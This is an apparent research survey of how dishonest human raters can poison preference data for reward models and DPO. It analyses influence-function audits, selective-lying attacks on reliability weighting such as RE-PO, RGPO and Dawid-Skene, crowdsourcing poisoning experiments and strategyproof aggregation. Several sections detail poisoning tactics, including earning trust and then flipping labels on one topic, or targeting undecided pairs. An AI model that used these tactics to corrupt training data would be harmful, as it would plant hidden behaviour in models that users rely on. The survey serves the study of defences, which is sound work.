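Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In the training data, the first animal was preferred to the second 99% of the time. The share preferring the second to the third varied from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and there were no comparisons between the first and the third. As that share rose, the model's preferences changed from near 0 to near 1 over a small part of the range. They changed more gradually when the first animal was preferred to the second only 50% of the time. Some of the sharp changes occurred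 where the theory did not predict them, and the researchers suggest that biases in the model or difficulties in training may be the cause.

Near-certain predictions are common in at least one widely used reward model. On 8,552 pairs from a public test set, NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave the human-preferred answer a probability of 0.99 or more 21% of the time. An older, smaller reward model from OpenAssistant did so 2% of the time. NVIDIA trained its model with the scaled loss, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell whether the loss is responsible.

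The margin loss is more directly connected to this problem because it widens the gaps. On the pair where 75 of 100 raters prefer A, it can produce a gap of 3.7, which corresponds to a 98% probability (own calculation). Raters who exaggerate their grades could therefore push the gaps for ordinary disagreements into the range where predictions for other pairs become sensitive.

### Finding biased labels in a reward model

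Developers can use influence functions to look for bad labels. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, using a reward model built from Llama-3-8B. They took 15,000 labels from a public Anthropic dataset and imitated biased raters by flipping 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one version, and 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers in another.

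They also needed a small set of trusted labels, called a validation set. For length bias they chose 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was short, and for sycophancy 171 pairs in which it was helpful and objective. A training label's influence score estimates how much the loss on the validation set would change if that label had more weight. A positive score means the label makes the model worse at predicting the trusted choices.

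A randomly chosen flipped label had a higher score than a randomly chosen untouched one 80% of the time for length bias and 71% of the time for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and the other scoring methods tested reached about 60%. The scores are useful for deciding which labels to check by hand, but too inaccurate for deleting labels automatically.

The researchers then applied the length-bias test to the original data, without flipping any labels. People who reviewed the 100 labels with the worst scores judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. The method found many more errors than random sampling did, but more than half of the labels it flagged were not errors.

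The results depend heavily on the choice of validation set. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough to detect the bias, but the 80% fell to 62% when Min and colleagues took the validation set from HelpSteer2 instead of from the same source as the training data. A developer also has to guess what an attacker wants, because a validation set of short, good answers would help to find raters who favour long ones but might not help to find raters who target a medical topic.

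The experiment used neither metadata weights nor real dishonest raters. Adding a weight to the formula multiplies a label's score by that weight, so a false label with a weight of 3 should be easier to find, as long as it hasn't moved the model too far towards agreeing with it. Adding up the scores of all of one rater's labels would estimate that rater's total effect, which a developer could use to remove harmful crowd workers.

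An attacker could use the same calculation. In a simulation, Min and colleagues used influence scores to bring a non-expert rater's priorities closer to those of an expert who had labelled only 432 pairs, and agreement between the two rose by 15.8%. An attacker with access to the dataset could replace the expert's labels with examples of harmful behaviour and learn which labels to flip to encourage that behaviour.

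Deleting the labels with the worst scores has so far brought little improvement. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a reward model with one billion parameters on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. Removing the 10% of labels with the most harmful influence scores raised its accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. A simpler method, which leaves out the Hessian and only checks whether two labels pull the model in similar directions, was no better than random deletion at finding harmful labels, but it was better than influence functions at finding the most helpful ones.

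### How reliable are influence estimates for large networks?

The formula for logistic regression is exact for very small changes in weight, because the loss has a single lowest point and training can reach it. Large networks rarely meet either condition. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions to be fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

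The Hessian of a network with billions of parameters is also too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. Min and colleagues compressed the slope of each label's loss from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. This took 11 hours for 100,000 labels, after which they could calculate all the scores in about a minute and a half. They acknowledge that the approximation error may grow with model size, and that nobody can check it against exact values at this scale.

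For neural networks, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets the result of an influence function as how much the trained model would respond if an example had more weight. This is slightly different from whether the model would change if it were retrained without a label, and is arguably more relevant to weighted labels. Retraining is also an imperfect standard, because two training runs on identical data can differ by more than the effect of one label.

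*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether influence functions find the right training examples for language models. The researchers trained pairs of models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model in each pair was trained on every sentence, and the other only on sentences that did not contain a particular fact or grammatical pattern. After checking that only the first model had learned the fact or pattern, the researchers looked at which sentences received high influence scores. These sentences were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or pattern.

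Like many others, Sindlinger and colleagues rescale every example's slope to the same length so that a few extreme examples don't dominate the results. This would be a mistake in an audit of weighted labels. A label with a weight of 50 has a slope 50 times as long as it would with a weight of 1, and rescaling removes that difference (own derivation). The audit would show which way the label pulls but not how hard.

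Coordinated raters may also make the effect of a single label harder to trace. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to a language model with four billion parameters, then tested whether influence methods could trace its answers back to the right documents. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 did. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Fifty false labels that all favour the same kind of answer might be similarly hard to trace, although the experiment did not involve preference labels.

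Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the factor 1 − p. Once a network has learned an example well, p is close to 1 and the example's slope is almost zero, so the example appears to have little influence even if the network learned the fact from it. A false label's influence would be underestimated in the same way if the reward model were large enough to memorise the label. The researchers removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With both changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. Nobody appears to have tested these changes on a reward model with dishonest raters.

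An influence score for a reward model also doesn't measure how a label affects a language model trained on that reward model's scores. *RL-IF* (2026) points out that most influence methods assume fixed training data, whereas in reinforcement learning the model's changing behaviour determines what it learns from next. A false label that barely changes the reward model's average accuracy could still do harm if it raises the score of a bad kind of answer that the language model then learns to produce.

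## Can a rater earn a high weight and then misuse it?

A reliability score applies to everything a rater submits, so true labels on some pairs can raise the weight of false labels on others. In experiments, this tactic works against several scoring methods. It works best on pairs where honest raters are undecided or the model's confidence is low.

### Scoring raters without an answer key

Most scoring methods descend from a procedure that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates the right answers and the raters' reliability together, from nothing but the labels. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, describe the version for questions with two possible answers. In outline:

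1. Guess the right answer to each question, for instance by majority vote.
2. Score each rater by how often their labels match the guesses.
3. Guess again, giving raters with high scores more say, and repeat until the results stop changing.

The full method uses probabilities instead of firm guesses. It also gives each rater two scores, one for questions whose true answer is "yes" and one for questions whose true answer is "no", because some raters make one kind of mistake more than the other.

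Suppose one rater with a score of 0.9 chooses answer A, and two raters with scores of 0.6 choose B. The first rater's vote multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The other two votes each divide the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds of A are then 4 to 1, so the first rater outweighs the other two (own calculation).

Dawid-Skene takes a weighted vote. Chen, Yang and colleagues proved in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (2023) that the weights are logarithms of the raters' estimated probabilities. With a single score q per rater, the weight is log(q / (1 − q)), which is 0.41 for a score of 0.6, 2.2 for 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99. One rater with a score of 0.99 can therefore outvote eleven with scores of 0.6 (own calculation). A score below one half gives a negative weight, so a rater who always lies ends up helping, because their vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

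The loop runs over the whole dataset at once, so the order of the labels doesn't matter. An attacker can lie on the first day, before building up any trust, as long as enough of their other labels match the consensus.

The loop can also reward a successful lie. Once the attacker's vote overturns the answer to a question, the next round counts that vote as correct and the honest votes as mistakes. The attacker's score rises and the honest raters' scores fall, which makes the next answer easier to overturn.

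### How RE-PO weights a label

Dawid-Skene needs several opinions on each question, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair. Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, extends the idea to comparisons by estimating the items' Bradley-Terry scores and the raters' reliability together. RE-PO, by Cao and colleagues, does something similar for language models. It uses the model being trained in place of the other raters and treats a label as doubtful when it contradicts the model's prediction.

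Write p for the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice, and η for the rater's score. Then

odds that the label is correct = p/(1 − p) × η/(1 − η).

Converting these odds back into a probability gives the weight w. The opposite label gets weight 1 − w, so the push on the score gap is w − p (own derivation). The rater's new score is the average of w over all their labels.

Take a label to which the model gives a 10% chance, so the model's odds are 1 to 9. A score of 0.70 multiplies them by 2.33, for a weight of 0.21. A score of 0.99 multiplies them by 99, for a weight of 0.92. The table adds other scores (own calculation):

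| Rater's score | Weight of the label | Push towards the rater's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The rater with a score of 0.99 pushes the model about 7.7 times as hard as the rater with 0.70. Under the ordinary loss, both would push with a force of 0.90, so RE-PO never gives this label more force than the ordinary loss would. The trusted rater gains influence only because RE-PO discounts other raters more.

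How much a liar's high score matters depends on the honest raters' scores. When the model gives the right answer a 90% chance, it takes nine true labels to balance one false one under the ordinary loss. Under RE-PO, it takes 15 if the liar has a score of 0.99 and the honest raters have 0.70. If everyone has 0.99, it takes about eight, slightly fewer than without weighting (own calculation).

The second case is closer to what Cao and colleagues found on MultiPref, where most raters had scores near 1 and a minority had clearly lower ones. A dishonest rater who passed as honest in such a group would have little more influence than under equal weighting. The main loss is that the developer expects protection from the scores and doesn't get it.

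### Lying on a few pairs

Suppose a rater labels 1,000 pairs honestly except for 20 on one topic, where they always choose the worse answer. If the model confidently agrees with the 980 true labels, those labels have weights near 1. Even if the 20 false labels had zero weight, the rater's score, which is the average weight, would still be 0.98. At that score, a false label to which the model gives a 10% chance has a weight of 0.84 and pushes the model more than four-fifths as hard as it would under the ordinary loss (own calculation).

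Cao and colleagues proved that RE-PO's scores converge to each rater's true reliability from any starting point between 0 and 1, provided that the model's probabilities match the true ones and are not all one half. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of misuse, because it assumes that a rater is equally likely to be wrong on every pair. RE-PO's formula for the probability of a label uses the same η on every pair, and the first step of the proof relies on this. The rater in this example is wrong about 2% of pairs overall but 100% of pairs on the chosen topic. A score of 0.98 is therefore correct as an average, but a score for that topic alone would be zero.

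The score can also come out higher than the share of true labels. If the model gives the better answer a 90% chance on every pair, it predicts that even a perfectly reliable rater will choose the other answer 10% of the time. An attacker can therefore lie on up to 10% of the pairs, pick the answer the model rates higher on the rest, and still finish with a score of 1, so that every lie counts at full weight (own derivation). This limit shrinks as the model becomes more certain, falling to 1% of pairs when the model gives the better answer a 99% chance.

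This is still a considerable obstacle. In the 90% case, the attacker has to give nine true labels for every false one, while under the ordinary loss every label could be false. Once more than 10% of the labels are false, the score falls so quickly that further false labels reduce the attacker's total influence. An attacker who wanted 800 false labels on a medical topic would have to add 7,200 true ones (own calculation), which would benefit the developer.

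Undecided pairs are much easier to attack. When p is one half, the weight equals the rater's score exactly, so the label does not change the average. Once other labels have established the score, the attacker can lie on any number of such pairs without losing reliability. With a score of 0.98, each lie has a push of 0.48, compared with 0.50 under the ordinary loss (own derivation).

At the start of DPO training every pair is in this position, because the model is still identical to the frozen copy that DPO compares it with. This makes p exactly one half for every pair, so RE-PO cannot distinguish true labels from false ones. It has to learn from most of the data before it can identify the exceptions. On a topic where attackers supply most of the labels, the model would learn the false labels first, and RE-PO would then treat them as likely to be right and raise the attackers' scores. Cao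 and colleagues mention a related danger, that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels, though they saw no sign of it with the well-trained models they used.

New accounts also start with some trust. In the main experiments, every rater starts with a score of 0.90, and each batch of training data moves the score a tenth of the way towards the average weight of that rater's labels. One false label that the reward model considers 10% likely would lower the score only from 0.90 to 0.86 (own calculation). An attacker with many accounts could therefore give a few false labels from each without giving any true ones first.

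If the dataset doesn't record who gave which label, RE-PO uses one score for the whole crowd, as Cao and colleagues did in their main experiments. They note that this shared score equals the average of the individual scores, which is enough to estimate the overall error rate. But a rater who lies every time then gets the same score as everyone else. With individual scores, RE-PO would soon treat that rater's labels as evidence for the opposite answer.

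RE-PO appears to help with ordinary errors. On MultiPref, where each rater had an individual score, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached a win rate of 41.1% with RE-PO, compared with 36.7% with DPO. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare the model's answers with reference answers and corrects for length. In an example from another dataset, the preferred answer classified a text correctly but then added a series of invented exercises. RE-PO gave that label a weight of only 0.037.

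To check the theorem, Cao and colleagues added artificial noise to copies of a dataset, and the estimated scores closely followed the true ones. In one test they left the first rater's data unchanged and made the second rater's progressively worse, and the method tracked both. This noise is spread over all the pairs, so the test satisfies an assumption that a rater who lied only on selected pairs would violate.

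### Experiments with disguised workers

Miao and colleagues tested selective lying on three older crowdsourcing datasets, in which many people answer the same simple questions. They added fake workers and aggregated all the answers with Dawid-Skene. The attacker knew the method and every honest label. A program chose the fake answers by alternately running Dawid-Skene on all the labels and adjusting the fake ones to change more of the final answers while keeping the fake workers' scores high.

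The resulting strategy was to agree with the honest workers on tasks where their answer was hard to overturn and lie on the others. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* (Tahmasebian et al.) describes the same tactic, with attackers answering some tasks reliably to get past the scoring and answering the targeted tasks wrongly.

In one dataset, 64 honest workers judged whether people in 2,134 photographs were smiling with real enjoyment, giving about eight labels per photograph. Adding two fake workers changed more than 10% of the final answers. Each gave 250 labels, slightly fewer than the average honest worker, and together their labels made up under 3% of the total (own calculation). When fake workers made up 27% of the workforce, nearly half the answers changed.

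Simpler attacks achieved very little. Fake workers who always contradicted the consensus got very low scores, and those who answered at random scored around one half. Fake workers using the optimised strategy scored high compared with the honest ones.

The number of honest labels per question made a large difference. In a dataset of 1,000 tweets with 20 labels each, the optimised attack changed at most about 2% of the answers, even when 27% of the workers were fake. The study counts any change from the original result as a success, even if the original was wrong, so some of the changes may have been corrections.

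Chen and colleagues made the attack more realistic by assuming that the attacker doesn't know how the platform combines labels. Their program plans the attack against a stand-in method, and the attacker relies on it also working against the real one. They also made the attack more powerful by letting the fake workers choose which questions to answer, so that they can look for the ones on which honest workers disagree.

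Attacks planned against Dawid-Skene, or against a simpler version with one score per worker, transferred well to the eight methods tested. They turned an average of 26%, 41%, 11% and 55% of correct answers into wrong ones on the four datasets. The fake workers were only 3% to 6% of the workforce, but each labelled half of the questions. Five fake workers out of 181 supplied about 45% of the labels (own calculation) on the dataset with the 55% result, while fake workers supplied 11% on the dataset with the 11% result. Limiting the number of tasks per person would have prevented much of this.

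Many platforms mix in gold questions, to which they already know the answer, to catch bad workers. Chen and colleagues tested two fake workers on ten such questions per dataset:

| Dataset | Fake workers' average score | Honest workers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events in a text | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Opinions about companies | 0.87 | 0.80 |
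| Matching product descriptions | 0.91 | 0.79 |

The paper's conclusion that the fake workers looked even more able than the honest ones holds for only two of the four datasets. On the other two they scored somewhat worse, though probably not by enough to stand out, because honest workers varied widely. Gold questions usually have clear answers, and a careful attacker answers those truthfully anyway.

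The attack was much weaker when the attacker knew less. When the attacker could see the honest labels on only 30% of the questions and used one to five fake workers who each labelled 30% of the questions, the attack reversed 0.2% to 1.8% of the correct answers. A contractor normally doesn't see other raters' labels. They could run a public reward model on the pairs to guess which ones are close, but this would be less accurate than seeing the votes.

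These experiments measure changes in the answers to a fixed list of questions. A reward model has to generalise from its labels to new answers, which could either weaken the effect of a few dishonest labels or spread it. Preference data also tends to have far fewer labels per item than the tweet data that resisted the attack, which makes it more like the more vulnerable datasets in this respect.

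### Ratings on a numerical scale

Truth discovery methods estimate correct values and workers' reliability together. Some handle numbers instead of yes-or-no answers, which makes them relevant to graded preferences and helpfulness ratings. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked two such methods in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*.

The first, called CRH, takes a weighted average of the ratings for each item and then updates the weights:

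worker's weight = log(total squared error of all workers / squared error of this worker).

"Error" here means the distance from the current averages, since nobody knows the true values. The logarithm keeps the weights fairly close together. Among 38 workers, one with a tenth of the others' squared error would have 1.6 times the weight of any other (own calculation). The second method, the Gaussian truth model, gives each worker a weight of one divided by their estimated variance, so a worker with a tenth of the variance has ten times the weight.

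Fang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the method and the honest ratings, but restricted each fake rating to the range that honest workers had used for the same item. As in the study by Miao and colleagues, a program alternated between running the method and adjusting the fake ratings. The fake workers ended up rating normally on some targets where they could do little damage, which raised their weights on the remaining targets.

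In one dataset, 38 people had rated the emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The attack targeted 60 of the texts. With 10% fake workers, the reported average estimation error under CRH was 93.69. This figure is the mean squared difference between the results before and after the attack. Its square root is 9.7, so the result for a typical targeted text moved by about ten points on the 200-point scale (own calculation).

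That is still a large effect for so few people. By the paper's formula, 10% means four fake workers beside the 38 real ones, and one fake rating beside the ten honest ones on each targeted text. In a plain average of eleven ratings, a single rating would have to lie about 107 points from the mean of the others to move the result by 9.7 (own calculation). Few texts would have had honest ratings spread widely enough to allow such a rating, which suggests that much of the shift came from the fake workers' extra weight. In a separate comparison with 20% fake workers, the fake workers did end up with higher weights than the honest ones. Random ratings within the same range raised the error only slightly.

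The paper proposes two defences. The first is the median of weighted averages. The developer sorts an item's ratings from lowest to highest, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. Extreme ratings land in the outer groups, so they have little effect on the median. The developer doesn't need to know whether an attack is under way. The defence weakens as the number of fake workers grows. On a dataset of temperature forecasts with 30% fake workers, the error was still 14.57, which corresponds to about 3.8 degrees.

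In the second defence, the developer measures how much the estimates would change without each worker, removes the workers with the largest effect and recalculates. This reduced the errors further, but the developer has to know how many workers are fake, which Fang and colleagues say makes the two defences hard to compare. If nobody were attacking, the second defence would remove the honest workers whose ratings affected the estimates most, and these might be the people with unusual but accurate judgement.

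A developer could apply the first defence to graded preferences only when several people rate the same pair. Deleting influential raters doesn't require repeated ratings, although the developer would have to estimate each rater's effect on the reward model instead of on an average.

### Weakening honest labels by disagreeing

RGPO, Huang and colleagues' method, converts agreement into a weight, and the way it does this determines how much damage a dissenting vote can do.

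RGPO first runs Dawid-Skene with three possible labels (one answer is better, the other is better, or they tie) and gives each rater a reliability score. It takes the most probable label as the truth. For the raters who did choose an answer, it then adds up the reliability scores on each side and converts the totals into shares P and 1 − P. The consistency measure is

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).

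With four equally reliable raters, a single dissenter changes the shares to 0.75 and 0.25 and lowers s from 1 to 0.19. If RGPO used s directly as the weight, one person could cut the influence of three honest votes by four-fifths.

It does not, because it first rescales the measure:

weight = ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1), with λ = 1 by default.

The function tanh is zero at zero and stays below 1, so the weight always lies between one half and one. Whatever the value of λ, no pair can count more than twice as much as another. With the default setting, the results for four equally reliable raters are (own calculation):

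| Votes | Consistency measure | Final weight | Compared with a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 100% |
| 3 to 1 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 67% |
| 2 to 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 57% |

A lone dissenter therefore removes a third of the pair's weight instead of four-fifths. If 5% of raters always disagreed with the others, about 19% of pairs would have at least one such rater, and the total weight of otherwise unanimous pairs would fall by about 6% (own calculation, assuming random assignment). This loss would hardly matter if it were spread over a whole dataset. Attackers who can choose their tasks could concentrate on one topic, but they still could not reduce a pair's weight by more than 43%.

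The rescaling doesn't seem to reduce quality. Huang and colleagues introduced it to make training more stable, not to stop attackers. On AlpacaEval 2, their Llama model had a length-corrected win rate of 35.5% with the unscaled measure, the same as with plain DPO, and 38.3% with rescaling.

Constant dissent lowers a rater's own reliability score, but this gives limited protection because the consistency measure weights raters in direct proportion to their scores. A dissenter with a score of 0.3 against three raters with 0.65 still removes 20% of the pair's weight. A high score has far more influence in the earlier step, where RGPO decides which answer won. In a simplified version with two possible labels, a dissenter with a score of 0.9 would outweigh three raters with scores of 0.6. The dissenter's answer would get a probability of 73% (own calculations) and become the label for the whole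 group.

The rescaling also has no effect on pairs that RGPO drops from training because a tie is the most probable label. Simple voting classified 12% of comparisons as ties in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, while RGPO's estimates classified 29% and 32% as ties, respectively. Votes for a tie don't enter the consistency measure, but they count when RGPO estimates the true label, so a rater could use them to get pairs removed. A rater who voted for a tie on everything would soon lose influence, because Dawid-Skene learns such habits, but one who did so on only one topic could keep a good score on the rest through the same averaging that protects the selective liar.

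Huang and colleagues regard the extra ties as a benefit because ties remove pairs on which the evidence is unclear, and their results support this for honest data. Using the estimated labels without weighting by consistency raised the win rate from 35.5% to 37.5%, about two-thirds of the full improvement. A developer who kept every tied pair to prevent deletion might therefore lose some of the method's benefit.

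## When does an ordinary rater gain by exaggerating?

Whether a strategic rater gains by overstating a preference depends on how the developer combines the ratings.

In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a rater whose honest score is 3 pulls down the average by reporting 0 when two others each report 6. If the developer used the median, the result would be 6 either way.

Gaining from the lie also depends on correctly guessing the other raters' scores. If they each give the answer a 1, an honest 3 produces an average of 1.7, while a 0 lowers it to 0.7, further from what the rater wants (own calculation). Conitzer and colleagues note that raters may have less incentive to lie if they don't know the other votes or the voting rule. They add that developers often can't guarantee that raters won't know these things, just as they can't guarantee computer security through obscurity.

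### Why everyone moves to the end of the scale

Suppose three raters compare answers A and B on a scale from −3 ("B is much better") to 3 ("A is much better"), and the developer averages their grades. Two raters slightly prefer A and one strongly prefers B, so their true grades are 1, 1 and −3 (own calculation):

| Reported grades | Average |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, −3 (all honest) | −0.33 |
| 3, 1, −3 (one rater exaggerates) | 0.33 |
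| 3, 3, −3 (two raters exaggerate) | 1.00 |

If one of the two raters who prefer A claims 3, the average moves closer to their true grade of 1. If the other does the same, the average reaches 1. The rater who prefers B is already at the end of the scale and can't exaggerate in response.

Now suppose the true grades are 3, 3 and −1, so the raters who prefer A are the ones with strong preferences. Honest grades would average 1.67. The rater who prefers B gains by claiming −3, which makes the reports 3, 3 and −3 again. The two groups' true grades are very different, but the developer receives the same reports from both and learns only which answer each rater prefers.

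NVIDIA's scaled loss loses its information in the same way if every rater chooses "much better", because every comparison then gets the same weight. A rater who honestly chooses "slightly better" while the others choose "much better" has a third of their influence, which gives that rater a reason to exaggerate too.

Hired raters don't seem to exaggerate on a large scale. Only about 17% of HelpSteer2 tasks ended in "much better", by the earlier estimate from the published spread of grades. Many contractors probably care more about their pay than about how the model behaves. The incentive to exaggerate is likely to be stronger for volunteers, activists or users who will be affected by the result.

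### Exaggerating without a strength scale

Raters can still have a reason to lie after the grades are removed. Suppose five raters compare each pair among three answers. Three rank the answers B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. B beats A by three votes to two, and the fitted reward gap between them is 0.41 in B's favour. If the two raters who prefer A report that preference truthfully but falsely claim that C is better than B, the gap becomes 0.31 in A's favour (own calculation).

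This works because a reward model ranks answers by their total number of wins when its training data includes every pair equally often. This is the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival a voter places below it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this hidden voting rule can give annotators a reason to misreport, and argues that they become strategic once they understand it.

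*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which ordinary pooled training does reward honesty. The conditions are that raters always choose the answer they prefer, that training and deployment involve the same questions, and that the finished model chooses between answers at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The model then has the same average effect as picking a random rater for each question and answering as that rater would. Falsely claiming that C beats B would backfire, because the model would choose C over B more often. In the five-rater example, the lie helps the rater only if the developer trains the language model to give the top-scoring answer nearly every time (own derivation).

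Their result still holds when some raters count more than others, but only if the developer fixes the weights before seeing the reports. Weights based on stated strength or response time don't meet this condition, because the rater can change them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that picking a random rater, which ignores how strongly people feel, can do arbitrarily badly when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. They found only a limited loss in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where people did not have the extreme mix of preferences behind the worst case.

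### What voting theory rules out

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that when people may rank the outcomes in any order, every voting rule with three or more possible outcomes either always follows a single voter or sometimes lets someone gain by lying. Adding chance helps little, because the only rules under which nobody can gain by lying are then lotteries between following one voter and choosing from a fixed pair of outcomes.

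The median avoids this result by applying to a narrower kind of preference, called single-peaked. Each person has one favourite point on a scale, and outcomes never get better as they move away from it in either direction (Laraki and Varloot, 2021, *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*). In 1980 Moulin proved that, for such preferences, every strategyproof rule that treats voters alike is a median of their reports and some fixed values chosen by the designer, which rules out the average.

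Medians can also be inconsistent with each other when one judgement constrains another. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the example of experts who estimate a country's productivity, employment and total output. Each expert's figures are consistent, but the median productivity times the median employment is 2,756 billion euros, while the median output is 2,900 billion.

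Reward models have the same problem, because each answer has a single score and the gaps between scores have to add up. Suppose three raters have these preferences (own calculation):

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Rater 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 4 |

No set of scores can match all three medians, because gaps of 1 and 1 imply a gap of 2 between A and C. Dietrich and List proved that this difficulty is general. When three or more judgements constrain one another, no rule can always give consistent results while also treating people equally, staying neutral between competing views and leaving nobody an opportunity to gain by lying. They add that whether people take the opportunity depends on what they know about the others and how much they value telling the truth.

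### A median of reward models

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies these ideas to methods that estimate a separate reward function for each rater. It begins with examples in which a rater gains by lying under existing methods.

In one example, which I have restated in terms of detail and warmth, rater 1 values only detail and rater 2 values only warmth. The developer can deploy a balanced model, which scores 0.5 on both, or a dry one, which scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the developer picks the balanced model, because its total reward is 1 and the dry model's is 0.75. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as rater 2 likes it, warmth cancels out of the total and the dry model wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Rater 1's true reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie also works against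 MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to protect the worst-off rater.

In another example, one rater ruins the result for everyone else in exchange for a tiny benefit. The rater claims to strongly prefer a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about, because the only model with that feature also gives the rater that benefit. The lie works only if the claimed preference is as strong as those of all the other raters combined (own derivation). A developer could block this particular lie by limiting how strong any one person's estimated preferences can be.

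Raters in this setting only choose between answers, but they can still exaggerate a preference by choosing the same answer more consistently than they otherwise would. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who values one answer 0.5 more than another picks it 62% of the time (own calculation). If they pick it every time, their estimated preference will be far stronger than their true one.

The paper's alternative, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

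1. Fit a separate reward function to each rater's labels, with a range of uncertainty around every estimate.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' coefficients.
3. Choose the model that does best when the uncertain medians take their least favourable values.

No rater could gain by lying if the estimates were perfect, but with real data, estimation errors can change a median's sign and allow a small gain. The gain is at most a constant times κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of labels per rater, and κ grows when those labels cover the possible models poorly. Collecting four times as many labels from each rater therefore halves the limit.

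The guarantee assumes that the developer can adjust each feature of the model independently, so the model can become more detailed without becoming longer or less warm. That assumption removes the links between judgements that make the median fail in Dietrich and List's theorem. It is a strong assumption for text, because more detailed answers are usually longer.

Without such an assumption, ensuring honest feedback can greatly reduce the total reward. The paper proves that any strategyproof method with k raters achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total reward. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite model but share a second choice that they like almost as much. The shared choice gives a total reward of nearly 10, while choosing one rater's favourite gives about 1. The example is extreme, and raters who broadly agree would lose much less.

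Under the independence assumption, the median method's loss of quality is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n), leaving out logarithms and coverage.

The first term shrinks as more raters take part, but the second grows unless each rater also gives many more labels. If the number of raters doubles, each must give four times as many labels to keep the second term from growing, which is eight times as many in total (own calculation). HelpSteer3 has about 19 to 32 ratings per rater, far too few to fit a separate reward function with many features.

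The first term also relies on the median preference being close to the average, which is true when preferences are spread symmetrically. If 60% of raters have a coefficient of −1 for some feature and 40% have a coefficient of 2, the average is 0.2, but the median stays at −1 no matter how many raters join (own derivation). The method then follows the majority's mild preference and ignores the minority's stronger one.

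*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also considers full strategyproofness too restrictive, and instead limits how much groups of raters can gain by misreporting.

### Scoring confidence against the outcome

A developer who eventually learns the right answer can reward raters for stating their confidence accurately. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people expect to earn most by reporting what they really believe. A common version pays

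1 − (report − outcome)²,

where the report is the stated probability that A is better, and the outcome is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a rater believes that A is better with a probability of 70%. The table compares this squared rule with one that pays 1 minus the plain difference (own calculation):

| Stated confidence in A | Expected pay, squared rule | Expected pay, plain difference |
|---|---|---|
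| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the squared rule, the honest report earns the most. Scoring by the plain difference between report and outcome rewards claims of certainty, because it doesn't punish large errors heavily enough. Laraki and Varloot caution that scoring rules suit cases where experts can be paid after the outcome, so they don't help when the outcome is far in the future.

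### Weights that follow accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use the squared rule to set influence instead of pay. Training proceeds in rounds, for instance one a week. In each round the raters state how likely one answer is to be better than another, and the developer takes a weighted average. After seeing which answers customers really preferred, the developer updates each rater's weight:

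new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

Every rater's weight shrinks, but accurate raters' weights shrink more slowly, so their share of the total grows. With five raters and 100 rounds, the paper's formula gives an α of about 0.12. After 50 rounds, a rater with an average squared error of 0.1 has 3.4 times the weight of one with an error of 0.3 (own calculation).

Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the total squared error of the weighted average minus that of the best single rater. They prove that with N raters and T rounds, regret is at most

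3√(T ln N / 2).

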